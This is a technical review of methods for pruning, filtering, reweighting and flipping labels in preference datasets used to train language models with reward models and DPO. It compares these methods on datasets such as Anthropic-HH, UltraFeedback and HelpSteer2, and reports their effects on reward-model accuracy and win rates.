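# Pruning and curating preference datasets: methods, their differences from geometric redundancy tests, and effects on model quality

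## Preference pairs and what makes one dispensable

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses. A person or a model has marked one response as better (the *chosen* response) and the other as worse (the *rejected* response). Developers train language models on tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs to make the models' answers more helpful and less harmful. Pruning a preference dataset means removing some of its pairs, ideally without making the trained model worse. Training on fewer pairs takes less compute, and some pairs are bad enough that a model may do better without them.

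In one pair from a public dataset, a user who has been chatting about things to do on a date says that board games are a great idea and asks for other recommendations. The chosen response offers to invent a custom game for the couple. The rejected response suggests dancing, a hike, a visit to the beach or cooking together. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this pair in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* as an example of a labelling mistake, since only the rejected response answers the question.

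### Where pairs come from

That pair comes from Anthropic-HH, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic ("HH" stands for helpful and harmless). For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Workers who wanted help picked the more helpful reply, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one, so anyone training a harmless model has to treat the harmful pick as the rejected response. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) uses a version with about 169,000 pairs in its comparison of cleaning methods.

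Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset is far smaller, with ten thousand pairs (*HelpSteer2*, 2024). For a later version, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators which response was better and by how much. Before releasing the data, they dropped the pairs on which annotators' ratings were far apart or cancelled each other out, leaving 7,118.

Models can also judge responses. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models and used GPT-4 to score them, which yielded 340,025 pairs. Many later experiments use a reduced version with one pair per prompt. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset of about 81,000 pairs in Yeh and Li's version, combines human and model annotation. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) provides the dataset both with a single overall preference and with separate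 preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Forum votes are a third source. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset holds 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments. As *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains, a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other and still got the higher score. The rule accounts for timing because earlier comments have longer to gather votes.

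### From a pair to a trained model

The older way to use these pairs is to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score, and then to push the language model towards high-scoring responses by reinforcement learning. Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

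Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ the score. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, by minimising the average loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

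$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss. Adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. They start from the usual reinforcement-learning goal, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. For any given reward the best model has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

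$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the response. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss, with $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training:

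$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The *implicit reward* is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is positive when the trained model gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does.

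Each DPO step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c))$. When training starts from the reference model, every implicit reward is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.05 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to about 0.95 when it is 3 lower. Pairs that the model has already learned therefore have little effect on further updates. The pairs with the largest weights are those that the model's implicit rewards rank in the opposite order to the label. These may be the most instructive pairs in the dataset or they may be mislabelled, and the loss does not distinguish between the two cases.

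### Two margins and a vector

Many pruning methods rank pairs by the difference inside $\sigma$, which researchers call the margin. An *external margin* comes from a separate reward model or judge $r_{\text{ex}}$, and an *implicit margin* from a DPO-trained model's own implicit reward:

$$m_{\text{ex}} = r_{\text{ex}}(x,y_c) - r_{\text{ex}}(x,y_r), \qquad m_{\text{im}} = \hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)$$

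(Some papers omit $\beta$, which rescales the implicit margin but keeps the ranking.) The implicit and external margins are not interchangeable. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) plots them against each other on UltraFeedback and finds only a weak correlation. Some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external one, but implicit margins from two Llama models of different sizes agreed closely. Calling a pair "low-margin" therefore tells the reader little unless the source of the margin is also given.

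A margin is a single number, and it hides *what* makes one response better. The *difference vector* keeps that information. Let $h(x,y)$ be the list of features by which a network represents a response. Then

$$z = h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)$$

If the reward is linear in those features, with weights $w$, the margin is exactly $w \cdot z$. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression as a local approximation for DPO, assuming that nearby pairs share roughly the same $w$. For example, if the two features are accuracy and politeness and $w = (1,1)$, pairs with $z = (2,0)$ and $z = (0,2)$ both have a margin of 2, but the first is evidence about accuracy and the second about politeness.

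### Measures of quality

*Reward-model accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. RewardBench, a widely used public test, measures accuracy this way. In most of its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues found that training with the top-scoring reward model does not guarantee a good language model.

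To evaluate the language model itself, researchers usually report a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a rival's, or an *average reward*, the mean score that a separate reward model gives its answers. Yeh and Li use a win-tie rate, which counts ties as successes, so a model can score above 0.5 without being better than its rival. If 30% of comparisons end in ties, two equally good models will each score 0.65. With any of these measures, a model trained on a selected subset also needs to be compared with one trained on a random subset of the same size.

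### Five claims behind "low value"

Researchers use the terms of data selection loosely. Deng and colleagues consider pairs redundant when two reward models disagree on them, while Zhang and colleagues consider pairs redundant when their difference vectors point the same way. A pair may be called dispensable for at least five separate reasons: its label is wrong, it teaches nothing or cannot be learned, it harms held-out performance, it repeats another pair, or it follows from other pairs. Any one of these can be true of a pair when most of the others are false.

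The board-games pair has a wrong label, but it may not do measurable damage. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four datasets and describe reward-model accuracy as unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. That overstates their results, since with 30% flipped the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Still, a few wrong labels among thousands may well leave accuracy unchanged. Accuracy depends only on which response the reward model scores higher, and the noise mostly reduced the models' confidence before it changed that ranking.

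A pair can also be correctly labelled and useless. If the chosen response is a sound answer and the rejected one is a string of random characters, a reward model trained on other pairs will very likely score the sound answer far higher already, so the loss is close to zero and training on the pair changes almost nothing. At the other extreme are pairs that no model could learn to predict. Another Anthropic-HH user asks for more things to do in San Diego. The chosen response proposes Legoland and the zoo, and the rejected one proposes shopping and craft beer. Either response could correctly be labelled as better, because the choice depends on the user, and the prompt gives no information about them. Researchers disagree about which pairs between these extremes are most useful. Deng and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest margins, whereas *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by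 DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) treats difficult pairs as the valuable ones.

Whether a preference pair harms a model depends on what the model is tested on. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness pairs did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Most of those pairs presumably had reasonable labels and contained plenty of useful information. They were harmful only when the models were tested on the other quality. Methods that estimate each pair's effect directly also depend on the choice of test. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) works with about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and estimates influence from 100 validation pairs, so which pairs count as harmful depends on those 100.

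A preference pair can be redundant and still be excellent. If a dataset contains two copies of such a pair, one can be removed, but not both. Forum data naturally produce exact copies, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) merges text-identical responses before using them.

A pair can follow from other pairs without resembling any of them. Suppose GPT-4 gives three UltraFeedback responses A, B and C overall scores of 5, 4 and 2. Of the three resulting pairs, the preference for A over C follows from the other two. The vector $h(A) - h(C)$ is the sum of $h(A) - h(B)$ and $h(B) - h(C)$, so any linear reward that ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C. Removing the A–C pair therefore leaves the *feasible reward set*, meaning all the linear rewards that agree with the data, unchanged. But a method that keeps pairs with large margins would pick A–C first, because it has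 the largest external margin of the three.

Closeness also doesn't guarantee that one pair follows from another. The difference vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ are nearly parallel, and a similarity test would probably merge them. But a reward with weights $w = (0.05, 1)$ gives the first a margin of $0.05$ and the second a margin of $-0.05$, so it satisfies the first preference and violates the second.

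### Removing, reweighting, flipping

Pruning starts from pairs that already have labels. Related work selects which pairs to label, to save annotators' time. Mislabelling is not yet a concern at this stage because the pairs have no labels. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) ranks candidate pairs by implicit margin, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes the wider approach as a sequence of experiments, each chosen to reveal the most about an unknown preference.

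Reweighting keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues multiply a pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly the annotators preferred the chosen response, which amounts to repeating pairs with stronger preferences. On the same data, this raised their reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. Removing a pair is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, and accidentally duplicating a pair gives it a weight of two.

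Flipping a label instead replaces the evidence with its opposite. This repairs a pair only if the label was wrong and the other response is better, which is true of the board-games pair but perhaps few others. When Yeh and colleagues examined Anthropic-HH pairs on which annotators disagreed, they attributed only 2% to mislabelling, 28% to subjective questions, and 66% to annotators applying different criteria or thresholds. In other pairs, both responses are bad. For example, one user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both replies advise on how to do it, so flipping the label would only change which burglary advice the model learns to give.

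## Pairs with wrong or unreliable labels

To find bad labels to remove or flip, researchers usually compare the recorded labels with a model's judgments and treat any conflict as a sign of error, because rereading every pair by hand is slow and expensive. The model is sometimes wrong, so this method also flags some correct labels.

### Three sources of a second opinion

The simplest approach is to use a strong language model as a judge. Yeh and Li give GPT-4o a prompt and both responses and ask it to score each response. They randomise the order of the responses because judges can favour a response for its position. They treat the label as wrong if the rejected response gets the higher score. This method takes one model call per pair and no training.

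The judge's mistakes cause the filter to flag correct labels and miss wrong ones, and they matter most when the dataset is fairly clean. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the judge picks the better response 75% of the time. It will flag 375 of the wrong labels and 2,375 of the right ones, so about six of every seven flagged pairs will be labeled correctly. That accuracy is realistic. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that language models working without human guidance agreed with human-verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones.

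Asking the judge to label the same pair several times helps only partly. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) used GPT-4 to relabel Anthropic-HH pairs four times and identify the ambiguous ones. Disagreement among the four answers shows uncertainty in the judge's labels, but a judge with a consistent bias gives the same wrong answer every time.

Another approach is to find labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset. Yeh and Li train eight reward models on the dataset itself, each from a different random seed, and average their external margins for every pair. They call this average the reward gap, and treat the $p$% of pairs with the smallest gaps as mislabelled. They try $p$ values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and report whichever works best. The method requires eight training runs, plus the runs needed to choose $p$.

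A reward-gap filter needs no outside judge, but it reproduces biases that the dataset's annotators share. It can catch scattered mistakes because the reward models learn the general pattern and give the mislabelled pairs small gaps. When many annotators make the same mistake, the models learn it too, and the correctly labelled exceptions get the smallest gaps. A bias towards longer replies is a likely example. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on forum votes. Early in training, a model's rankings matched 82% of the votes in which the longer reply had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. A filter built from such a model would disproportionately remove pairs in which people preferred the shorter reply.

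Choosing $p$ also amounts to guessing how many labels are wrong, and estimates vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, flagged 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic-HH and 48% in the Stanford Human Preferences data. If the figure for PKU-SafeRLHF is right, removing even 10% of that dataset would discard at least six good labels for every bad one. The highest estimates may be too high, because Cleanlab compares labels with a model's predictions, and a model that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of all two-way labels. The 48% may mainly reflect how hard Reddit votes are to predict.

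Voting among existing reward models avoids relying on a single judge and requires no training runs. Yeh and Li use six public models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. A model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The majority rule requires at least four votes against a label, and the unanimous rule requires all six. Either rule requires six scoring passes over the data.

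The majority rule catches more wrong labels than the unanimous rule, but it also flags many more right ones. If each of the six models is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority rule flags about 415 wrong labels and 357 right ones in the same 10,000 pairs. The unanimous rule flags about 89 wrong labels and hardly any right ones.

It is doubtful, though, that the models' errors are independent. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. If all six models made the same mistakes, they would be no better than one judge under either rule.

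### Skywork's human-checked filter

A filter should work better if its reward models learn from labels that people have checked carefully. Liu and colleagues applied such a filter to 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, after removing duplicates and overlaps with benchmarks, and kept 26 million.

The labelling effort began with about 80,000 pairs and lasted about nine months. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, and what a good answer would need, then wrote a guideline for judging it. Human annotators checked the labels against these notes. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and could have a language model run code, but they made the final judgement themselves. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

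The team used these checked labels in a loop that ran eight times. In each round they trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-verified pairs. They then retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool wherever the reward model was wrong or uncertain, taking eight for each mistake and as few as one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

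The examples greatly increased the language models' agreement with the verified labels, to 93% on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones. People working without language-model tools reached only 81% and 76%, so human labels were a good standard only when the annotators had help. Unaided human checks also helped less in training. Adding checks based only on the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, whereas the full procedure raised it by 3.2.

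No human checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Liu and colleagues filtered them using the best reward model from the loop and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. One filter kept a pair if the best model agreed with its label, and otherwise left the decision to the language-model judges. A stricter filter kept a pair only if the gold model and either the best model or the judges agreed with its label. They also flipped the labels of some discarded pairs and reused them.

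To test the filters, they took random samples of kept and flipped pairs and asked people which response was better. They repeated the test with two of Skywork's older public reward models as the filters.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Older Llama-based model (8B) | 69% | 57% |
| Older Gemma-based model (27B) | 72% | 61% |
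| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the loop | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

With the two older models, about 40% of flips replaced a label that people thought was right. Combining them worked no better than using the Gemma-based model alone, as one would expect if they tend to make the same mistakes. The gold model alone did far better than the two combined.

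Some of the 92% agreement may come from the team's own guidelines, if the people in the test followed them too, because the gold model learned from labels made under those guidelines. The figure also may not apply to datasets of human votes. The automatic stage contained only pairs that people had not originally labelled, so a flip there usually reverses a machine-generated label.

Human guidance also determined whether flipping was worthwhile. On an early version of the data, the reward model trained on unfiltered pairs averaged 72.2 on the benchmarks after eight rounds. Filtering with human guidance raised this to 79.0, and adding the flipped pairs raised it to 83.0. Without human guidance, filtering gave 74.2 and adding the flipped pairs gave 74.5. This small gain fits the agreement rates, because if nearly half the flips are wrong, the good and bad ones largely cancel out. In Yeh and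 Li's comparison too, removing suspect pairs mostly worked better than flipping them.

### Filtering forum votes

The WorldPM experiments used labels based on people's votes. Wang and colleagues collected 800,000 pairs each from Quora and StackExchange and labeled the reply with more net votes as chosen. They then scored every reply with Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, a large public reward model. They dropped the pairs in which the rejected reply scored higher and trained a smaller reward model on the rest.

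Filtering the Quora data raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% and improved the other four benchmark scores. Filtering the StackExchange data raised RewardBench accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.9%, and one of the other scores fell slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to StackExchange's stricter moderation, which leaves fewer bad labels to find. Using a second filtering model did not help. On a larger StackExchange set of two million pairs, accuracy was 85.9% without filtering, 86.9% with the Qwen filter and 85.7% when two reward models both had to agree with the vote.

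The team then trained reward models only on discarded StackExchange pairs. The model trained on the pairs whose labels the Qwen model most strongly disagreed with scored 15.8% on RewardBench, below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing all its answers would have given 84.2%, about the same as training on kept pairs. The discarded votes evidently reflected a consistent preference opposite to the benchmark's.

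One explanation is that the discarded votes were wrong and needed flipping. Wang and colleagues think instead that the filter sorts pairs by agreement with the reward model, so training on the remaining pairs copies that model's preferences, and that many of the apparent errors are real human preferences. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because pairs selected for contradicting a reward model will teach the reverse of that model's preferences whether the voters were careless or wanted something else. Only new human judgements can separate the two, and Skywork's figures suggest that the answer depends on the filter. When people rechecked the flipped labels, they agreed with the original label 8% of the time for the best filter and 43% for the worst.

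### How much noise a reward model tolerates

Cleaning is worth less if wrong labels do little harm. The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain why reward models kept most of their accuracy when Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels. If a judge prefers the better response with probability $P$, and each label is then flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the dataset records the better response as chosen with probability

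$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $P = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this gives 0.66. The observed preference is weaker but still favors the same response, as it does for any $\varepsilon$ below one half. Random flips therefore shrink the margins a reward model learns without changing their signs, provided there is enough data to detect the weaker signal.

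Shen and colleagues report accuracy as a percentage of the model's best accuracy. This makes the losses look small, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. In their worst case, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic-HH kept 79% of its best accuracy. If that best was 70%, the model trained on flipped labels scored about 55%, barely better than guessing.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared two kinds of noise on HelpSteer2, where labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). One kind replaced some labels with a level drawn at random. The average RewardBench score fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, to 75.7% with half and to 72.2% with three quarters. The paper describes the result at one quarter as matching the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench, another benchmark, but overstated on RewardBench,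 where the score fell 3.9 points. Only three of the seven levels favour the wrong response, so replacing three quarters of the labels reverses about a third of them. The result with three quarters replaced is therefore broadly consistent with what Shen and colleagues found when they flipped 30% of labels.

The other kind, called systematic shift noise, seemed almost harmless, with a score of 84.6% even when every label was affected. The name is misleading, because each affected label moves one level up or down at random. A +2 becomes +1 or +3, and a +1 becomes at worst a tie, so no preference is reversed. The test shows that a reward model can cope with unreliable grades of preference strength, but it didn't cover annotators who share a bias.

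Annotators sometimes share biases. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers of varying assertiveness, and found that assertiveness skewed the rate of factual errors that annotators perceived. They also offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Because such errors all lean in the same direction, they don't cancel out as the dataset grows, and both reward models and reward-gap filters learn them as if they were preferences. The random mistakes that filters find most easily may therefore be the least harmful ones in a large dataset.

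### When both responses are bad

When Yeh and colleagues had people re-examine Anthropic-HH, the annotators could mark a pair "both are bad" instead of choosing one response. The automatic filters described above cannot do this because they only compare two scores. They keep the pair about robbing a neighbour's house as long as the chosen burglary advice scores higher than the rejected response.

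A developer could also use a judge's scores to drop every pair in which both responses fall below some minimum. Reward models are less suited to this because their training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so two terrible answers to the same prompt can both score highly.

How much harm the burglary pair does depends on how it is used in training. A reward model may learn a correct preference from it, since one reply may well be less harmful than the other. But the standard pipeline, which Yeh and Li follow, first trains the language model to imitate the chosen responses and then applies DPO. At the imitation stage the model learns to write burglary advice even if the label is accurate, so the pair should be left out of that stage.

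In some pairs, neither response is meaningfully better. Liu and colleagues found conversations in which a user asked something vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. Their annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't choose a better response, which probably loses very little useful data.

### When annotators disagree

Suppose ten people each add a pair to the dataset by comparing the same two responses, and six prefer A while four prefer B. All ten labels can be correct. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these pairs gives a margin of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, a slight preference for A. A filter that keeps only the majority preference removes the four pairs that favour B. The remaining six pairs all favour A, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and training makes the preference for A as strong as it can. Flipping the four labels instead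 creates the same problem, with ten pairs favouring A rather than six.

Pan and colleagues' own method carries a similar risk. During training, it leaves out a fixed share of samples, chosen mainly because their labels contradict the consensus among similar samples. This rule doesn't distinguish a careless annotator from one with an unusual but settled preference.

The evidence suggests that settled differences are common. Among the disagreements that Yeh and colleagues studied, far fewer came from mislabelling than from subjective questions and differing standards. The subjective cases included requests for recommendations, open-ended prompts and exchanges of greetings, where it is hard to say what would make a label wrong.

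Labels can also conflict because of how annotators are asked for their preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that rating responses separately and ranking them side by side can lead to contradictory preferences in up to 60% of the data, for both human and AI annotators. When the researchers asked people to explain some of these cases, differences in what the annotators valued were a major factor. Yeh and Li's judge-based filter scores each response, whereas Anthropic-HH's crowdworkers chose between two, so the filter may flag some labels only because the methods differ.

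Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences. In their early experiments, however, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text formatting. Wang and colleagues instead expect a model trained on contradictory preferences to learn what those preferences have in common. Neither team tested how well the resulting models serve the people whose preferences a filter removes.

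A developer could limit filtering to objective questions. These make up about three quarters of the pairs that Liu and colleagues classified, and guided language models agreed best with the verified labels on them. For the rest, the team's early experiments suggest an alternative to deletion, which is to give the model a written description of the preference behind each pair along with the responses. The team considers these results too preliminary to rely on. With such descriptions, two people can label the same responses in opposite ways without contradicting each other, for example because one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one.

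## Pairs that are too easy, too hard or too alike

A correctly labeled pair can still be a poor use of training time if it is too easy or too hard for the model, or if its two responses are so alike that the model learns something unintended. Researchers usually use margins to look for such pairs, but they disagree about whether to keep the pairs with the largest or the smallest margins.

### The gradient argument

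The case for small margins comes from the weight that DPO gives each pair, which is the factor $\sigma(-m_{\text{im}})$ in the pair's gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\,\sigma(-m_{\text{im}})\,\nabla_\theta m_{\text{im}}$$

The weight is 0.5 at an implicit margin of 0 but only about 0.018 at a margin of 4.

The weight depends on $\beta$ as well as on the responses. Suppose the log-probability ratios of the two responses differ by 40. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 4 and the weight is 0.018, but with $\beta = 0.01$ the margin is 0.4 and the weight is 0.40. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model learn more from each pair. Using $\beta = 0.01$, Deng and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model trained on 3,000 selected pairs did about as well as one trained on all 60,000.

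The gradient depends on $\nabla_\theta m_{\text{im}}$ as well as the weight. If two responses are nearly identical, any change that makes one more likely does the same for the other, so $\nabla_\theta m_{\text{im}}$ is small and the pair changes the model little even at a weight of 0.5. The margin in the formula is also computed from the current state of the model being trained. Every implicit margin is zero before training starts, so the formula can't rank the pairs at that point. Anyone selecting pairs in advance has to use margins from another model and assume that they predict which pairs will be useful for training the new one.

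### Keeping the smallest margins

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* uses the gradient argument to select pairs. The researchers computed each pair's implicit margin with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO and kept the 10% with the lowest margins. They then trained two different models on that subset: a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as a reward model, and Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with DPO.

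Their derivation gives the most weight to pairs with a margin of zero. This is true only if no margin is negative, because the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the margin falls below zero. The researchers acknowledge this and set negative margins aside as undesirable, but their rule selects pairs in order of signed margin, starting with the most negative. In those pairs the scoring model favours the rejected response, which a label filter would treat as a sign of error.

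On four datasets, reward models trained on the 10% selected by the rule nevertheless scored between 1.3 and 4.0 points higher on RewardBench than models trained on a random 10%, although their accuracy on reasoning questions was lower on three of the four. The comparison with full datasets is less favourable than the paper suggests. It reports that the subset did better in over 67.5% of cases, but in its reward-model table the subset did better on only 11 of 20 scores, and the full dataset had the higher overall score on three of the four datasets.

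The researchers tested DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. Training on the selected pairs gave win rates 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than training on random pairs, and also higher than training on the full datasets. With this many prompts, chance alone can move a win rate near 20% by a point or two, but the selected pairs did better in all four results. On one dataset, scoring, selection and training took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs.

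Part of the margin rule's gain came from length, since the rule tends to pick longer responses. On the Skywork preference data, RewardBench accuracy was 71.9% with random selection, 73.0% with the longest 10% of pairs, and 75.9% with the margin rule.

The pairs with the very lowest margins may be bad training data. On the Stanford Human Preferences data, a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest margins scored 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 70.1% for the full dataset. Too little data probably doesn't explain the low score, because that 5% still contains about 19,000 pairs, and roughly 7,700 were enough on the Skywork data. The next 5% of pairs may make up for the bad ones.

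### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too hard for a given model to learn from, and that training on them makes the model worse. They measure difficulty as the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m_{\text{im}})$, of a model that has not trained on the pair. The loss falls as the implicit margin $m_{\text{im}}$ rises, from 4.02 at a margin of −4 to 0.69 at 0 and 0.02 at 4, so ranking pairs from easy to hard is nearly the same as ranking them from largest margin to smallest.

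Selective DPO splits the dataset in half, trains a model on each half and uses each model to score the other half. It does this for three random splits, which takes six models and gives every pair three scores. It then averages each pair's scores, keeps the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback and trains on those pairs from easy to hard.

On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral model's win rate was 12.5% with ordinary DPO and 28.9% with Selective DPO, and a Llama 3 model's was 15.5% and 25.3%. The paper reports these gains as "9–16%", meaning percentage points. They probably overstate the effect of selection, because the figures for ordinary DPO come from another paper's training runs and Selective DPO favours long answers, which judges tend to like. On the benchmark's length-controlled win rate, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points.

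In a second, better-controlled experiment, Gao and colleagues trained four models on each of two datasets, three times each, with a learning rate they had tuned for ordinary DPO. A reward model judged the answers. Training only on the easier pairs worked better than including the difficult ones for all four models on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Shuffling the easier pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones.

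Difficulty also seems to carry over between models. Across 40 training runs, four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 held-out pairs in much the same order. This supports using margins from another model, although a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with its own ranking than with one from a 3-billion-parameter model.

Gao and colleagues attribute the harm from hard pairs to the model's limited capacity, not to wrong labels. When they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, high-quality dataset, performance still declined. But flipping helps only if most of the flipped labels were wrong, so a sizeable minority of wrong labels could still have caused the harm.

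Their examples point to two problems. At around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance starts to fall, the labels are right but the tasks are hard for a 7-billion-parameter model, such as adding two long numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the very hardest pairs, some labels look plainly wrong. One prompt asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a short text. The rejected response is "Yes," while the chosen one gushes about how much fun the World Cup sounds and never answers the question. In the easiest pairs, by contrast, the chosen answers are plain and the rejected ones are full of giggling. The World Cup pair is therefore hard for a model that has learned to avoid such gushing, because its label contradicts the others.

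Results across model sizes are better evidence for the capacity explanation. Qwen 2.5 models did best with 64% of the data at 3 billion parameters, 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. Larger models could also tolerate wrong labels better, so this trend doesn't prove the capacity explanation. Still, a cut-off tuned on a small model may discard pairs that are useful for a larger one.

Leaving out hard pairs can also damage specific skills. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Mistral model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Some of its answers were correct but in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO.

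### Keeping the largest margins

Deng and colleagues favour pairs with large margins because of noise. Suppose a pair's true margin is 2, but the labeller perceives that margin plus an error that is equally likely to be +3 or −3. The better response then wins with probability $\sigma(5) = 0.99$ or $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, which averages 0.63. A reward model fitted to these labels would learn a margin of about 0.54, roughly a quarter of the true one, even though the errors average zero.

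With a true margin of 6, the same errors leave a learned margin of 3.7, so larger margins shrink proportionally less. Selecting pairs by their measured margins also favours those in which the error was positive, which inflates the learned weights and counteracts the shrinkage. Deng and colleagues don't show that the two effects cancel. As with randomly flipped labels, shrinkage explains why a model's margins are too small better than it explains why its rankings are wrong.

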